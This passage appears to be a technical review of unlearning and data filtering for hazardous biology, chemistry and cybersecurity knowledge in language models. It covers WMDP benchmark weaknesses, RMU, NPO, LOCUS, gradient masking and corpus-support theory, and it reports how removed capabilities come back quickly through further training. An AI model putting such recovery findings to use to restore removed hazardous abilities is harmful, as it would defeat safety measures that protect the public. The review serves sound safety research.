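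Guessable questions distort the measurement in two ways. Let $k$ be the share of questions whose answers a model knows and $g$ its success rate when it guesses. Its score is

$$A = k + (1-k)\,g.$$

A model that knows 30 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest correctly 40 per cent of the time scores 58 per cent. If a removal takes away all of its knowledge but none of its skill at guessing, the score falls only to 40 per cent, and the removal looks incomplete. If the removal also disrupts the model's reading of the options, the score falls to 25 per cent, and 15 of the 33 points lost come from worse guessing rather than lost knowledge. RMU, the method that pushes activations on hazardous text in an arbitrary direction, could well have this second effect. Sondej and Yang looked only at cybersecurity, and the biology and chemistry questions may not be as easy to guess.

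Multiple choice can also be the stricter test. When Sondej and Yang trained a model only to make the next word of a harmful answer less likely, the model largely stopped producing the answer but could still pick it out from a list. A free-response test alone would have made the removal look more successful than it was.

### Five per cent of the forget set

Removal needs only a small part of the forget set, which is another reason for doubt. WMDP's source documents include about 25,000 articles, but the usual RMU procedure trains on only the first 600. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested whether even fewer would be enough. (A coreset is a small part of a dataset that gives the same result as the whole.) They applied RMU and a second method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model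 away from its original predictions on the forget text. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions that Zephyr-7B then answered correctly. Results for the small samples are averages over five random draws.

| Forget data | Biology, RMU | Biology, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (original model)** | 64.7 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| **Full forget set** | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 31.8 |
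| **Random 10%** | 27.6 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| **Random 5%** | 28.0 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 32.8 |

Unlearning with a random 5 per cent of the forget set worked as well as unlearning with all of it. With RMU on biology, it also left general knowledge almost as intact, with an MMLU score of 56.7 per cent compared with 57.5 for the full set. More sophisticated ways of choosing the sample made little difference. RMU normally goes through the forget set once, but a 1 per cent sample needed over 70 passes to have a comparable effect. That is about as many steps as 0.7 of a pass over the full set, so unlearning still took an amount of training of the same order, but it didn't need the full set's variety of text.

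Training on 5 per cent of the papers also makes the model fail questions based on the other 95 per cent, so the effect is clearly general. A small sample could be enough because one ability lies behind all the answers, which would support the idea that hazardous biology is a single target. It could also be enough because the training taught the model to break down whenever the field's vocabulary appears.

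Pal and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They asked a language model to pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity in each small sample, then ran RMU on those words alone, kept in their original order without the text between them. This produced most of the drop in WMDP score. The keywords also cover far more than weapons. One passage in the forget set describes the bacteria that commonly cause urinary infections, and models unlearned on the full set, on 5 per cent of it or on keywords all continued it with gibberish. Sondej and Yang likewise judge that the existing biology and cybersecurity forget sets consist mostly of benign text.

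If vocabulary triggers the failure, a keyword should lower accuracy even where it is irrelevant. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of BLUR, a benchmark for cases where the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep. In ordinary MMLU questions, on subjects such as abstract algebra, they replaced one wrong option with a term common in the biology and cybersecurity forget sets. The right answer stayed the same, and the new option was, if anything, easier to rule out. Even so, the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent.

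Scores changed by less than two points for models unlearned with NPO, with gradient ascent (which trains a model to predict the forget text badly) or with SCRUB, another retraining method. Keywords therefore explain the coreset effect well for RMU but less well for NPO, which shows the same effect even though its scores changed little. Pal and colleagues suggest a further reason that would apply to both methods, which is that the documents in the forget set repeat one another. Two models with equal scores may also fail different questions. In some tests, later training on unrelated material undid the removal faster in models that had unlearned from a small sample, a difference that the WMDP score did not reveal.

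### Knowing facts and carrying out a task

WMDP mostly tests what a model knows, but the concern is what it can help somebody do. Li and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps. But they infer from a low score that a model probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. This inference is weaker when the user can supply the facts, because a model that can't recall a page of a textbook may still be able to explain the page if the user pastes it in.

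*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing help with tasks. Its 3,000 prompts, 500 for each of six scientific fields, are requests for something that regulations treat as hazardous. Jiang, Ma and colleagues classify only 0.2 per cent of the prompts as simple requests for a fact, and 61.2 per cent as requests for harmful writing or step-by-step guidance. Another language model, GPT-5, judges whether each answer violates a safety policy, and it agreed with human judges in 85 per cent of trial cases. The table shows the percentage of answers that violated the policy before and after RMU.

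| Field | Zephyr-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 93.0 → 87.0 | 79.2 → 57.2 |
| **Chemistry** | 75.0 → 77.8 | 67.0 → 65.8 |
| **Medicine** | 91.0 → 90.6 | 84.2 → 83.2 |
| **Pharmacology** | 98.0 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 97.4 |
| **Physics** | 91.4 → 92.2 | 77.4 → 80.4 |
| **Psychology** | 93.6 → 92.4 | 79.6 → 80.8 |

Only biology changed by more than three points. Jiang and colleagues say that both models had also unlearned chemistry, and conclude that the safety benefit doesn't extend to other subjects. But the two models have exactly the same MMLU scores as the ones that Li and colleagues made, which had unlearned only biology and cybersecurity. If they are the same models, as seems likely, the chemistry figures are evidence that removing biology has little effect on chemistry, but not evidence about whether chemistry can be removed.

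The biology figures are harder to reconcile with WMDP. Unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, not far above chance, yet the model still gave a prohibited answer to 87 per cent of the biology prompts. It may have given confident instructions that don't work, since the judge assesses whether an answer breaks the policy, not whether a scientist could follow it. The prompts may also concern parts of biology that WMDP doesn't cover. Experts could find out which by checking a sample of the answers for accuracy. Until somebody does, a low WMDP score is weak evidence that a model is no longer useful to an attacker.

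Barez and colleagues argue more generally for distinguishing knowledge from capability. They say that a fact can be fairly localised in a model, but a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, possibly across several fields. A harmful capability can therefore arise from parts that are all harmless. After the removal of knowledge about exploiting a security flaw, a model might reconstruct the method from basic programming concepts. It might also replace a deleted route to a compound with another derived from its remaining chemistry knowledge. Removing knowledge of a security vulnerability can also make a model less able to detect and avoid it.

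This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its force depends on how well a model can reason. Li and colleagues mention that a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them. That limitation becomes less reassuring as models improve, and current models already reason much better than the ones in these experiments. Researchers could test the argument safely by removing everything a model knows about making a harmless substance, such as a particular dye, and seeing whether it can work out the method from the rest of organic chemistry. If it can, even a complete forget set of hazardous texts will not be enough for a strong model.

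### Viruses, or dangerous viruses?

A removal aimed at hazardous biology should spare ordinary biology. Li and colleagues report results for RMU that allow a comparison of the two, where a score of 25 per cent is chance. Two of the three models are much larger than those in most removal experiments.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous biology (WMDP)** | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
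| **Virology (MMLU)** | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| **College biology (MMLU)** | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| **Hazardous chemistry (WMDP)** | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |

Unlearning unintentionally removed introductory virology from Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B at least as completely as it removed the target knowledge, while college biology declined only slightly. It evidently removed knowledge about viruses in general, whether safe or dangerous. The model also failed the 122 withheld questions after unlearning, but since it failed harmless virology questions too, this doesn't show that the public and withheld questions share anything specific to hazard.

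The chemistry scores barely moved, so "hazardous knowledge" doesn't behave like a single ability that spans the three fields. A drop in the chemistry score wouldn't necessarily have shown that it does, because unlearning can also damage a model generally. Li and colleagues also tried SSD, a method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set. It lowered Zephyr-7B's chemistry score by 12 points although chemistry wasn't a target, but this looks like general damage because it also lowered the MMLU average by 17 points.

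Some questions involve both benign and hazardous knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient is a toxin that could be used as a weapon, so it is unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer.

BLUR includes a cruder version of this overlap. Hu and colleagues turned WMDP questions on biology and chemistry into open questions and joined each to a harmless one on a college subject such as astronomy or mathematics. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer, with a score of 1 meaning all of it. Across five unlearning methods applied to Zephyr-7B, the scores were 0.19 to 0.33 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.03 to 0.10 when it was joined to a hazardous one.

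Part of that fall comes from asking two questions at once rather than from unlearning, since even an intact model will word its answer differently or run short of space for the second question. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the joined questions, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their examples do suggest that unlearning caused real damage. The original model could say something about both Euler's theorem and a problem with a laboratory sample of a virus. After gradient ascent with a penalty to preserve other answers, the model handled the theorem tolerably on its own, but it answered the joined question with a few words about the virus and then a string of symbols. A student who mentions a virus in passing could therefore lose help with mathematics.

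### What a rough target is good for

A developer can accept nearly all of this and still want to use WMDP. Like the Apgar score, which combines several signs of a newborn's health, it can be useful without measuring one specific thing. If removing knowledge from a model makes an attack harder, it has reduced the risk, even if the model also loses some harmless knowledge of virology.

The strength of this reply depends on who loses access to the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to virologists and security researchers whose identity it has checked. The loss of introductory virology then matters much less, because the people who most need it can still get it. This arrangement would work less well for chemistry, because far more people use general chemistry than virology, and a company can't vet every pupil who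 needs help with it.

The reply also works better as a defense of removing too much than of removing too little. A developer who removes too much can decide that the extra loss is acceptable, but one who removes too little may not know what remains. Developers can't tell from the WMDP average alone, as the purification example shows, and Zephyr-7B's answers to the biology prompts suggest that a good deal can remain. Tests from outside the benchmark are therefore especially necessary for developers who use a rough target.

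### Removing a subspace

Two methods from 2026 try to separate hazardous from harmless material inside the model. Both treat activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a few directions (a subspace) associated with the hazardous or the harmless material.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, call their method LOCUS. They pair each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. By swapping activations between the two prompts, they find the parts of the network that most affect whether the model prefers the right answer. At each of these parts, they record the difference between the two sets of activations, $\delta_i = a_h^{(i)} - a_b^{(i)}$, for every pair $i$. The directions along which these differences are largest form the hazardous subspace $V_h$. A similar calculation on general text gives a subspace $V_u$ to protect. They keep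 only the part of $V_h$ that lies outside $V_u$ and remove it from what the weight matrix $W$ can read:

$$Q = \mathrm{orth}\big[(I - V_u V_u^\top)\,V_h\big], \qquad W' = W\,(I - \lambda\, Q Q^\top),$$

where "orth" turns the remaining directions into perpendicular ones of length 1, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. A short round of further training then suppresses what is left, again avoiding changes that would harm general performance.

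Unlike Li and colleagues, Das and Roy did unlearn chemistry. LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 59.9 to 38.9 per cent and its average over chemistry, biology and cybersecurity from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent. The model kept 95.8 per cent of its performance on general tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered the average to a similar 39.8 per cent, but the model kept only 87.4 per cent of its general performance. A method that alters representations without LOCUS's other steps did nearly as well as LOCUS, with an average of 42.9 per cent and 94.0 per cent of general performance kept. Results were similar for two models of about 4 billion parameters. Das and Roy also report that removing one hazardous field interfered little with the other two, which is consistent with the chemistry scores after RMU.

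The LOCUS paper concludes that the hazardous capabilities are compact, because eight directions gave most of the benefit and going from 16 to 32 hardly helped. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes for a coherent target, but LOCUS removed about 60 per cent of Qwen3-8B's margin over guessing in chemistry, which left the score well above chance. The eight directions may be the accessible part of a capability that also exists elsewhere. WMDP both defines the target and serves as the main measure of success, so doubts about the benchmark also apply to the result. The figure for general performance combines broad tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and text prediction, so a model could lose most of its ordinary chemistry with little change in the figure.

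Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, begins from the harmless side. Ronchetti collects harmless queries that closely resemble hazardous ones, and finds the directions $V$ that account for 95 per cent of the variation in the model's activations on them. Any change $\Delta W$ to the weights must then pass through a filter:

$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - V V^\top).$$

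If an activation $h$ lies entirely within the protected directions, then $(I - VV^\top)h = 0$ and the change does not affect it. In the layers that Ronchetti edits, the protected directions take up only 8 per cent of the dimensions on average, which leaves most of them available for unlearning.

Ronchetti also tests beyond WMDP, using pairs of hazardous and harmless requests from another benchmark, ConceptGuard. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, while its accuracy on the matching harmless queries stayed at 100 per cent. The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3-4B, where compliance fell from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. A second version of the method edits the weights in one step without training. It lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 38.4 to 31.5 per cent in Granite-4.2-3B, but only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent in Gemma-3-4B. All four models in the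 study have 3 or 4 billion parameters.

Matched pairs are the right kind of test because a model can't pass by reacting to vocabulary that both requests share. Compliance is also closer to real misuse than a multiple-choice score, although a model that complies less often may still have the knowledge. The mathematical guarantee covers only the directions that Ronchetti's harmless queries used, so answers to harmless questions unlike those could still get worse. The boundary still depends on the dataset, and anyone compiling one for biology would have to decide whether the question about Botox counts as harmful or harmless.

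## How overlap between skills limits removal

Even if experts agreed on how to classify every question in biology, a developer could still fail to remove only the hazardous part, because it may overlap with the model's other capabilities. Hazardous and ordinary biology may share representations, so that the same neurons are used for both. One skill may depend on another, as debugging depends on knowing what a loop does. A model may also learn part of a skill from training data that contains no examples of it. Developers can reduce shared representations by training the model differently, but they can do much less about the other two kinds of overlap, which come from the skills themselves and the training data rather than from how a particular model stores what it learns.

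### Measuring entanglement

*Entanglement* is the degree to which two domains share representations or parameters inside one model. Most measures of it are based on activations. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) average a model's final-layer activations over each text, which gives a point for each text and a cloud of points for each domain. They compare the clouds in three ways. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds to the distance between them, and is higher for entangled domains. Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a higher-dimensional space and takes the squared distance between the two clouds' averages. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto many random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other. The last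 two measures increase as the domains move apart.

Das and Roy compare directions instead of clouds. The overlap between LOCUS's hazardous subspace $V_h$, which has $r$ directions, and its subspace for general ability, $V_u$, is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{r}\lVert V_u^\top V_h \rVert_F^2 = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if every hazardous direction lies inside the general one. In their three models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the two were partly separate. The hazardous knowledge was also partly concentrated. The most important fifth of the models' modules accounted for 47 to 58 per cent of the effect on hazardous answers, and the most important two fifths for 70 to 79 per cent.

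The hazardous knowledge was separate enough from other skills to be partly removed. When Das and Roy let 1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's weights change, the model's average score on the WMDP questions fell to 41.2 per cent and it kept 96.1 per cent of its general performance. Changing 5 per cent of the weights lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, but the model then kept 91.8 per cent of its general performance. Perhaps the remaining hazardous knowledge overlapped more with other skills, although changing five times as many weights would probably harm general performance more in any case.

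Within a single model, unlearning tends to damage knowledge close to the target most. *GONE* (2026) divides the facts that a model should keep into quarters by how similar their representations are to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by 10 per cent between the most and least similar quarters. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern for whole answers, whose wording changed more for examples near the forget set.

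Some damage to retained skills can be unavoidable for a geometric reason. Suppose training takes a small step of fixed size, and the step that achieves the most forgetting lies at an angle $\varphi$, less than 90 degrees, to the direction in which the loss on retained data rises fastest. The best step that doesn't raise that loss achieves only $\sin\varphi$ times as much forgetting, which is half as much at 30 degrees and about a tenth as much at 6 degrees. Forgetting faster than this requires some damage. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves a more general condition, which a developer can check before starting. The condition applies to one step at a time, so a longer sequence of steps might still avoid some of the damage.

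### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Comparisons within one model can't show that entanglement causes the damage, because facts with similar representations usually also concern similar topics. Wybitul and colleagues therefore kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model.

They did this with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed as a removal method. Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target domain. For biology, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. Training then treats each text in one of three ways:

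- On a biology article, the model computes the usual corrections to its weights (the gradients), but training discards all of them except those for the reserved weights.
- On some of the other articles, training switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On everything else, training proceeds as normal and can change any weight.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should delete biology and little else. The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish texts still mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, an effect they call absorption. In a model of English Wikipedia with 254 million parameters, masking removed more biology than filtering did for the same damage to other topics, although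 it slowed general learning by 6 per cent.

Wybitul and colleagues used the masking without the deletion. They trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia and applied masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps. By all three measures, more masking separated biology further from other topics, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent. As a control, they measured how far fields close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, were separated from the remaining topics. Masking treats these two groups alike, and the separation between them grew only a quarter to a third as much.

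They then ran RMU and two other unlearning methods on every model. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict non-biology text well and biology text badly, especially where it was confident. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on non-biology text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The table compares the most entangled model with the least entangled ones once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats.

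| Method | Damage to other topics | Damage to neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
| **Weighted gradient ascent** | About 4 times lower in the least entangled models | About 4 times lower |
| **RMU** | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| **Weight divergence regularisation** | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping margins of error | Slightly lower, with overlapping margins of error |

The effect may have been weakest for weight divergence because that method never uses the biology text, so it benefits less from a model that keeps biology separate. RMU did so little damage that differences between models were hard to detect in the neighbouring fields.

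This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, but the design can't isolate entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change other properties of a model, the most obvious being location, since masking gathers biology into a few reserved weights. An unlearning method might do less harm because biology is in one place rather than because its representations differ from those of other topics. Testing a model that separates the representations without reserving weights would help to settle this. The six models also fall into two groups, one with up to 40 per cent masking and one with at least 60, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two kinds of model than to a graded series. Finally, a loss increase of 0.4 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by only a third. A developer who wants to remove nearly all of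 a hazardous capability needs to know whether the advantage persists at much larger increases.

### Robot skills that are nearly perpendicular

Comparing weights is cheaper than comparing representations, and it seems natural that two skills would be easy to separate if learning them changed the weights in unrelated ways. An experiment with robots suggests otherwise. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The robots were simulated, and their skills included opening a drawer. For each skill $i$ the team trained an expert from a common starting point, treated the change in weights as the skill, and subtracted it from a model that had all the skills:

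$$\tau_i = \theta_{\text{expert},i} - \theta_{\text{start}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta_{\text{all skills}} - \alpha\,\tau_i.$$

For five of the ten skills in the main set of tasks, subtraction removed the target and left the other skills partly intact. It failed to remove three others, and for the remaining two it destroyed every skill in the model. Wang and colleagues then chose the best strength $\alpha$ for each of the five removed skills and tested the robots from new starting positions. Each edited robot failed its target task in all 20 attempts, but the other skills kept only 52 per cent of their original success on average, ranging from 78 per cent in the best case to 4 per cent in the worst. Every subtraction seriously harmed at least one skill with no obvious connection to the target. In an earlier test, a random change of the same size reduced success on the target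 by only about a quarter, so the size of the weight change doesn't fully explain the damage to the target.

Similarity between the weight changes did not predict how much subtracting one skill would harm the others. Cosine similarity averaged only 0.013 to 0.014 in each of four sets of tasks, yet the average success of the other skills after a subtraction ranged from 5.8 per cent in one set to 61.7 per cent in another. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the skills in the worst-affected sets share basic movements.

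The comparison is weak evidence because the four average similarities hardly differ, so they could not have explained any difference in damage. It does not show whether similarity predicts damage for individual pairs of skills. The set with 61.7 per cent also did well mainly because its skills resisted removal. Still, the result shows that removing one skill can damage others even when their weight changes are nearly perpendicular, which agrees with the finding that subtracting a coding adapter harmed mathematics. One reason may be that $\tau_i$ contains only the weight changes made when the model learned a skill. The skill also uses weights that were already there, and subtracting another skill can damage those.

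Removing several skills at once was harder still. Subtracting two reduced the robot's success on the remaining skills to 10 per cent, and subtracting three or more left it unable to do anything, even though the team weakened each subtraction to compensate.

### Skills built from other skills

When one skill depends on another, it can be impossible to remove the second without losing the first, even if the two share nothing by accident. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a task that let them control exactly which skills depend on which. Their small networks read a string of 64 ones and zeros, with extra digits at the front that tell the network which task to do. Each of four basic tasks is to determine whether a particular set of four digits contains an odd number of ones. The composite task is to determine the same for all 16 of those digits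 together.

Of 40 networks trained on both the basic tasks and the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within a tenth of that. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task did. Both groups saw the same number of composite examples in each training step, so the second group's failure wasn't due to seeing fewer of them.

The hard part is finding which digits matter. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already learned the four basic tasks only has to combine their four outputs. If this explanation is right, a two-layer network should do better than a single-layer one, because it can compute the basic tasks in the first layer and combine them in the second. Two-layer networks did learn the composite task much faster, and 27 of them succeeded, compared with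 19 single-layer networks. But 19 is still far more than none, so the basic tasks must also help in some way that doesn't require a second layer.

A developer who filters training data can therefore prevent a model from learning a skill by leaving out its parts, even if every example of the whole skill stays in. The drawback is that the parts may be harmless, and other skills may need them. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that nobody knows how strong such effects are in real data. They point out that a self-driving car can learn to drive without first reading a large body of text.

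Language models show a milder form of dependence. *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) reports the effects of leaving out parts of a training programme for reading long documents. Leaving out the logic exercises lowered scores on reasoning with calculations by 12.3 points, while leaving out the exercises in reasoning with calculations lowered logic scores by only 6.0. The damage to mathematics from deleting code neurons may be another case.

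Michaud and colleagues also tested whether skills with no logical connection end up in separate neurons. They trained networks on two composite tasks that used entirely different digits, then tried to keep one task and delete the other. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first task, trained the network briefly to repair that task, and checked whether the second could recover too. Often it partly recovered, but in some networks it was permanently lost. Some of the networks differed in width, and others differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Whether two skills can be separated may therefore depend on the particular trained copy of a model, so a developer who succeeds with one copy could fail with another.

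This kind of entanglement can at least be undone. Michaud and colleagues trained a network further on the first task, with a penalty that drives whole groups of weights towards zero. Afterwards, performance on the second task did not recover, no matter how many neurons they kept. The penalty could not have removed the basic answers while preserving the composite task, because the network computes the composite task from those answers.

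Michaud and colleagues tried to prune a billion-parameter language model so that it kept only the ability to predict Python code. After some repair training, deleting random neurons worked about as well as deleting those that seemed to matter least for Python. This seems to conflict with the finding that some neurons respond almost exclusively to code. Both can be true if deleting those neurons disrupts code prediction immediately but a model can rebuild the lost ability from what is left. The team didn't test what else their pruned models could still do.

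### What a model learns without examples

Removing every example of a skill from the training data may leave much of the skill in place, because models also learn it from the rest of the data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) worked out how much remains. In their clearest case, chess, they trained models to predict the next move in recorded games and withheld the skill of answering check, an attack on the king. The only legal answers to check are to move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack.

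They let the models read the games in full but trained them on only a fraction $f$ of the replies to check. The derivation assumes that a model's prediction at a position is a weighted average of what its training examples suggest. Replies to check have weight $f$ and the rest of the data has some weight $w$, so the probability of a move is

$$p_f(\text{move}) = \frac{f\,p_{\text{replies}}(\text{move}) + w\,p_{\text{rest}}(\text{move})}{f + w}.$$

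Recorded replies to check are always legal, so they add nothing to the probability of leaving the king under attack. All of that probability comes from the rest of the data. Write $\ell$ for the probability that each source gives to legal moves and $u$ for the probability that it gives to moves that leave the king attacked. In the odds of a legal reply, the denominator $f + w$ cancels:

$$O(f) = \frac{f\,\ell_{\text{replies}} + w\,\ell_{\text{rest}}}{w\,u_{\text{rest}}}.$$

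This is a straight line in $f$, so its two ends determine it:

$$O(f) = f\,O(1) + (1-f)\,O(0).$$

The odds of success are therefore $f$ times the odds of a fully trained model plus $1-f$ times the odds of a model that never trained on the skill. Marosi and Antal define *corpus support*, $\tau$, as what the rest of the data contributes, measured in units of what the skill's own examples add. Then $O(0)/O(1) = \tau/(1+\tau)$, and

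$$O(f) = O(1)\,\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

Take one position where a fully trained model makes a legal move with probability 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. If corpus support is 0.15, a model that never trained on a single reply to check has odds of

$$19 \times \frac{0.15}{1.15} \approx 2.48,$$

or a probability of about 0.71. Withholding every example has removed only a quarter of the success rate. The result changes a great deal if corpus support is lower, as this table for the same position shows.

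| Share of examples kept | Probability of success, support 0.15 | Probability of success, support 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **One in ten** | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| **None** | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The two values of corpus support come from the experiments. Support was about 0.15 early in training and about 0.014 once the models had become much better at predicting chess in general. It fell even though the models trained without the examples also improved. Over all positions, their odds of a legal reply grew by half, while the odds of fully trained models grew fivefold. The table also shows that leaks matter more as support falls. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples loses 10 percentage points of success when support is 0.15 and 47 when it is 0.014.

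The relation, a straight line in the odds, predicted the chess results very accurately without any fitting. It also worked for the capitals of countries in language models with 7 billion parameters, where the average error was 0.14 in log odds, compared with 0.61 for a prediction that ignored corpus support. It was only roughly accurate for another board game, for written codes for molecules and for matching brackets, where Marosi and Antal had to fit extra parameters.

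### What was missing from the chess models

Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check of a new game, the largest of these, with 163 million parameters, gave about half of its probability to legal replies, compared with 90 per cent for a fully trained model. Among the legal replies alone, however, its top choice was the move played in 68 per cent of games, close to the fully trained model's 70 per cent. Such models could already choose well among legal replies, and mainly lacked the rule that a check must be answered immediately.

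On a test set, both failures would look like weakness at answering check. The distinction matters for anyone who withholds data, because a rule is quick to teach. Marosi and Antal took a related model that had read the replies to check without training on them, and trained it on the missing examples. After the first million tokens, 0.9 per cent of what a new model needed to reach a fixed standard, a third of its probability had moved away from moves that ignored the check.

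Answering check also turned out to be more than one skill, although a chess teacher would put it under one heading. The researchers took a small model whose earlier training included no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which can't be blocked. This raised its probability of a legal reply to such checks from 0.57 to 0.90. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 0.39 to 0.35, exactly as it did after the same amount of training on ordinary moves, so training on knight checks did not help the model block.

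Some of the corpus support came from material closely related to the skill. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on positions in which a careless move would expose the king, corpus support fell by 63 per cent. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by 19 or 33 per cent, roughly in proportion to their size. A developer can therefore weaken a skill further by also filtering out data for closely related skills, but this weakens those skills too.

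### Cheaper to learn later

General progress also reduces the data that a model needs once the examples become available. Marosi and Antal took the most advanced chess models that had never trained on replies to check and returned all the examples. The models reached a fixed standard with 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of the tokens that a new model needed. (The figure is 3 to 7.5 per cent if one counts a short warm-up, which contained none of the returned examples.)

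To test whether more advanced models learn anything faster, the researchers made a control rule by shuffling the labels of the moves in a fixed way, so that each correct reply became a different move. A new model needed almost the same number of tokens to learn the shuffled rule as the real one, but the advanced models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the shuffled rule. Most of their advantage was therefore specific to the real skill, which they had already partly learned. The result was similar for capitals. A fully developed 7-billion-parameter model took 12 times as long to learn a shuffled list of capitals as the true one, while a new model took only 1.3 times as long.

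More advanced models needed fewer tokens to learn the withheld skill. When the examples returned fairly late in training, two 7-billion-parameter models learned the capitals with 15 and 22 per cent of the tokens that a new model needed. When the examples returned at the last checkpoint, the figures were 1.8 and 1.1 per cent. From earlier checkpoints, the models didn't reach the standard within the experiment. Among models that all scored near the bottom on the withheld skill, the score predicted which of two would learn it faster only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A prediction based on how well a fully trained model does at the same stage of general progress was right 85 per cent of the time. A test can therefore show that a capability is absent without showing how close the model is to acquiring it.

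The experiment most like real filtering concerned Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text from which they had removed 97 per cent of the Rust. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. When they trained it further on unfiltered text, it closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens, about 2 per cent of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. At first, 18 per cent of its programs compiled, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. After 500 million tokens, the figures were 37 and 41 per cent.

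The 2 per cent figure is somewhat low because it leaves out 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter let through and the filtered model had already read. Counting those, by the halfway point the model had used 28 per cent as much Rust as the unfiltered model. The result also comes from a single run. Smaller models trained without Rust, astronomy or Chinese give cleaner evidence. Eleven of twelve closed half the gap with 1.9 to 7.5 per cent of the usual amount of text in the missing domain, and that percentage didn't depend on model size.

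Models also regain a lost skill faster than they learn a new one. Starting from the same low performance, chess models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had lost it through unlearning or lack of practice. Models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of ordinary training, even though that training included no replies to check. Similarly, a robot whose drawer-opening skill Wang and colleagues had subtracted was back to 85 per cent success after 250 training steps, while a robot that had never learned the skill was still at zero.

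### Filtering as models improve

Rathi and Radford found both trends when they filtered medicine from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering set larger models back further, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Larger models also needed fewer medical texts, as a share of their original training, to catch up when fine-tuned. Unlearning with RMU was easier to reverse than filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as one whose training data had blank markers in place of medical tokens.

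Marosi and Antal's relations account for both trends, which are compatible because they involve different quantities. As models improve, a fully trained version gains more than a filtered one, so the deficit grows. But the filtered model also improves, so it has less left to learn from the missing examples. A developer who tracks only the deficit will conclude that filtering works better with every generation, even though the capability is becoming steadily easier to add.

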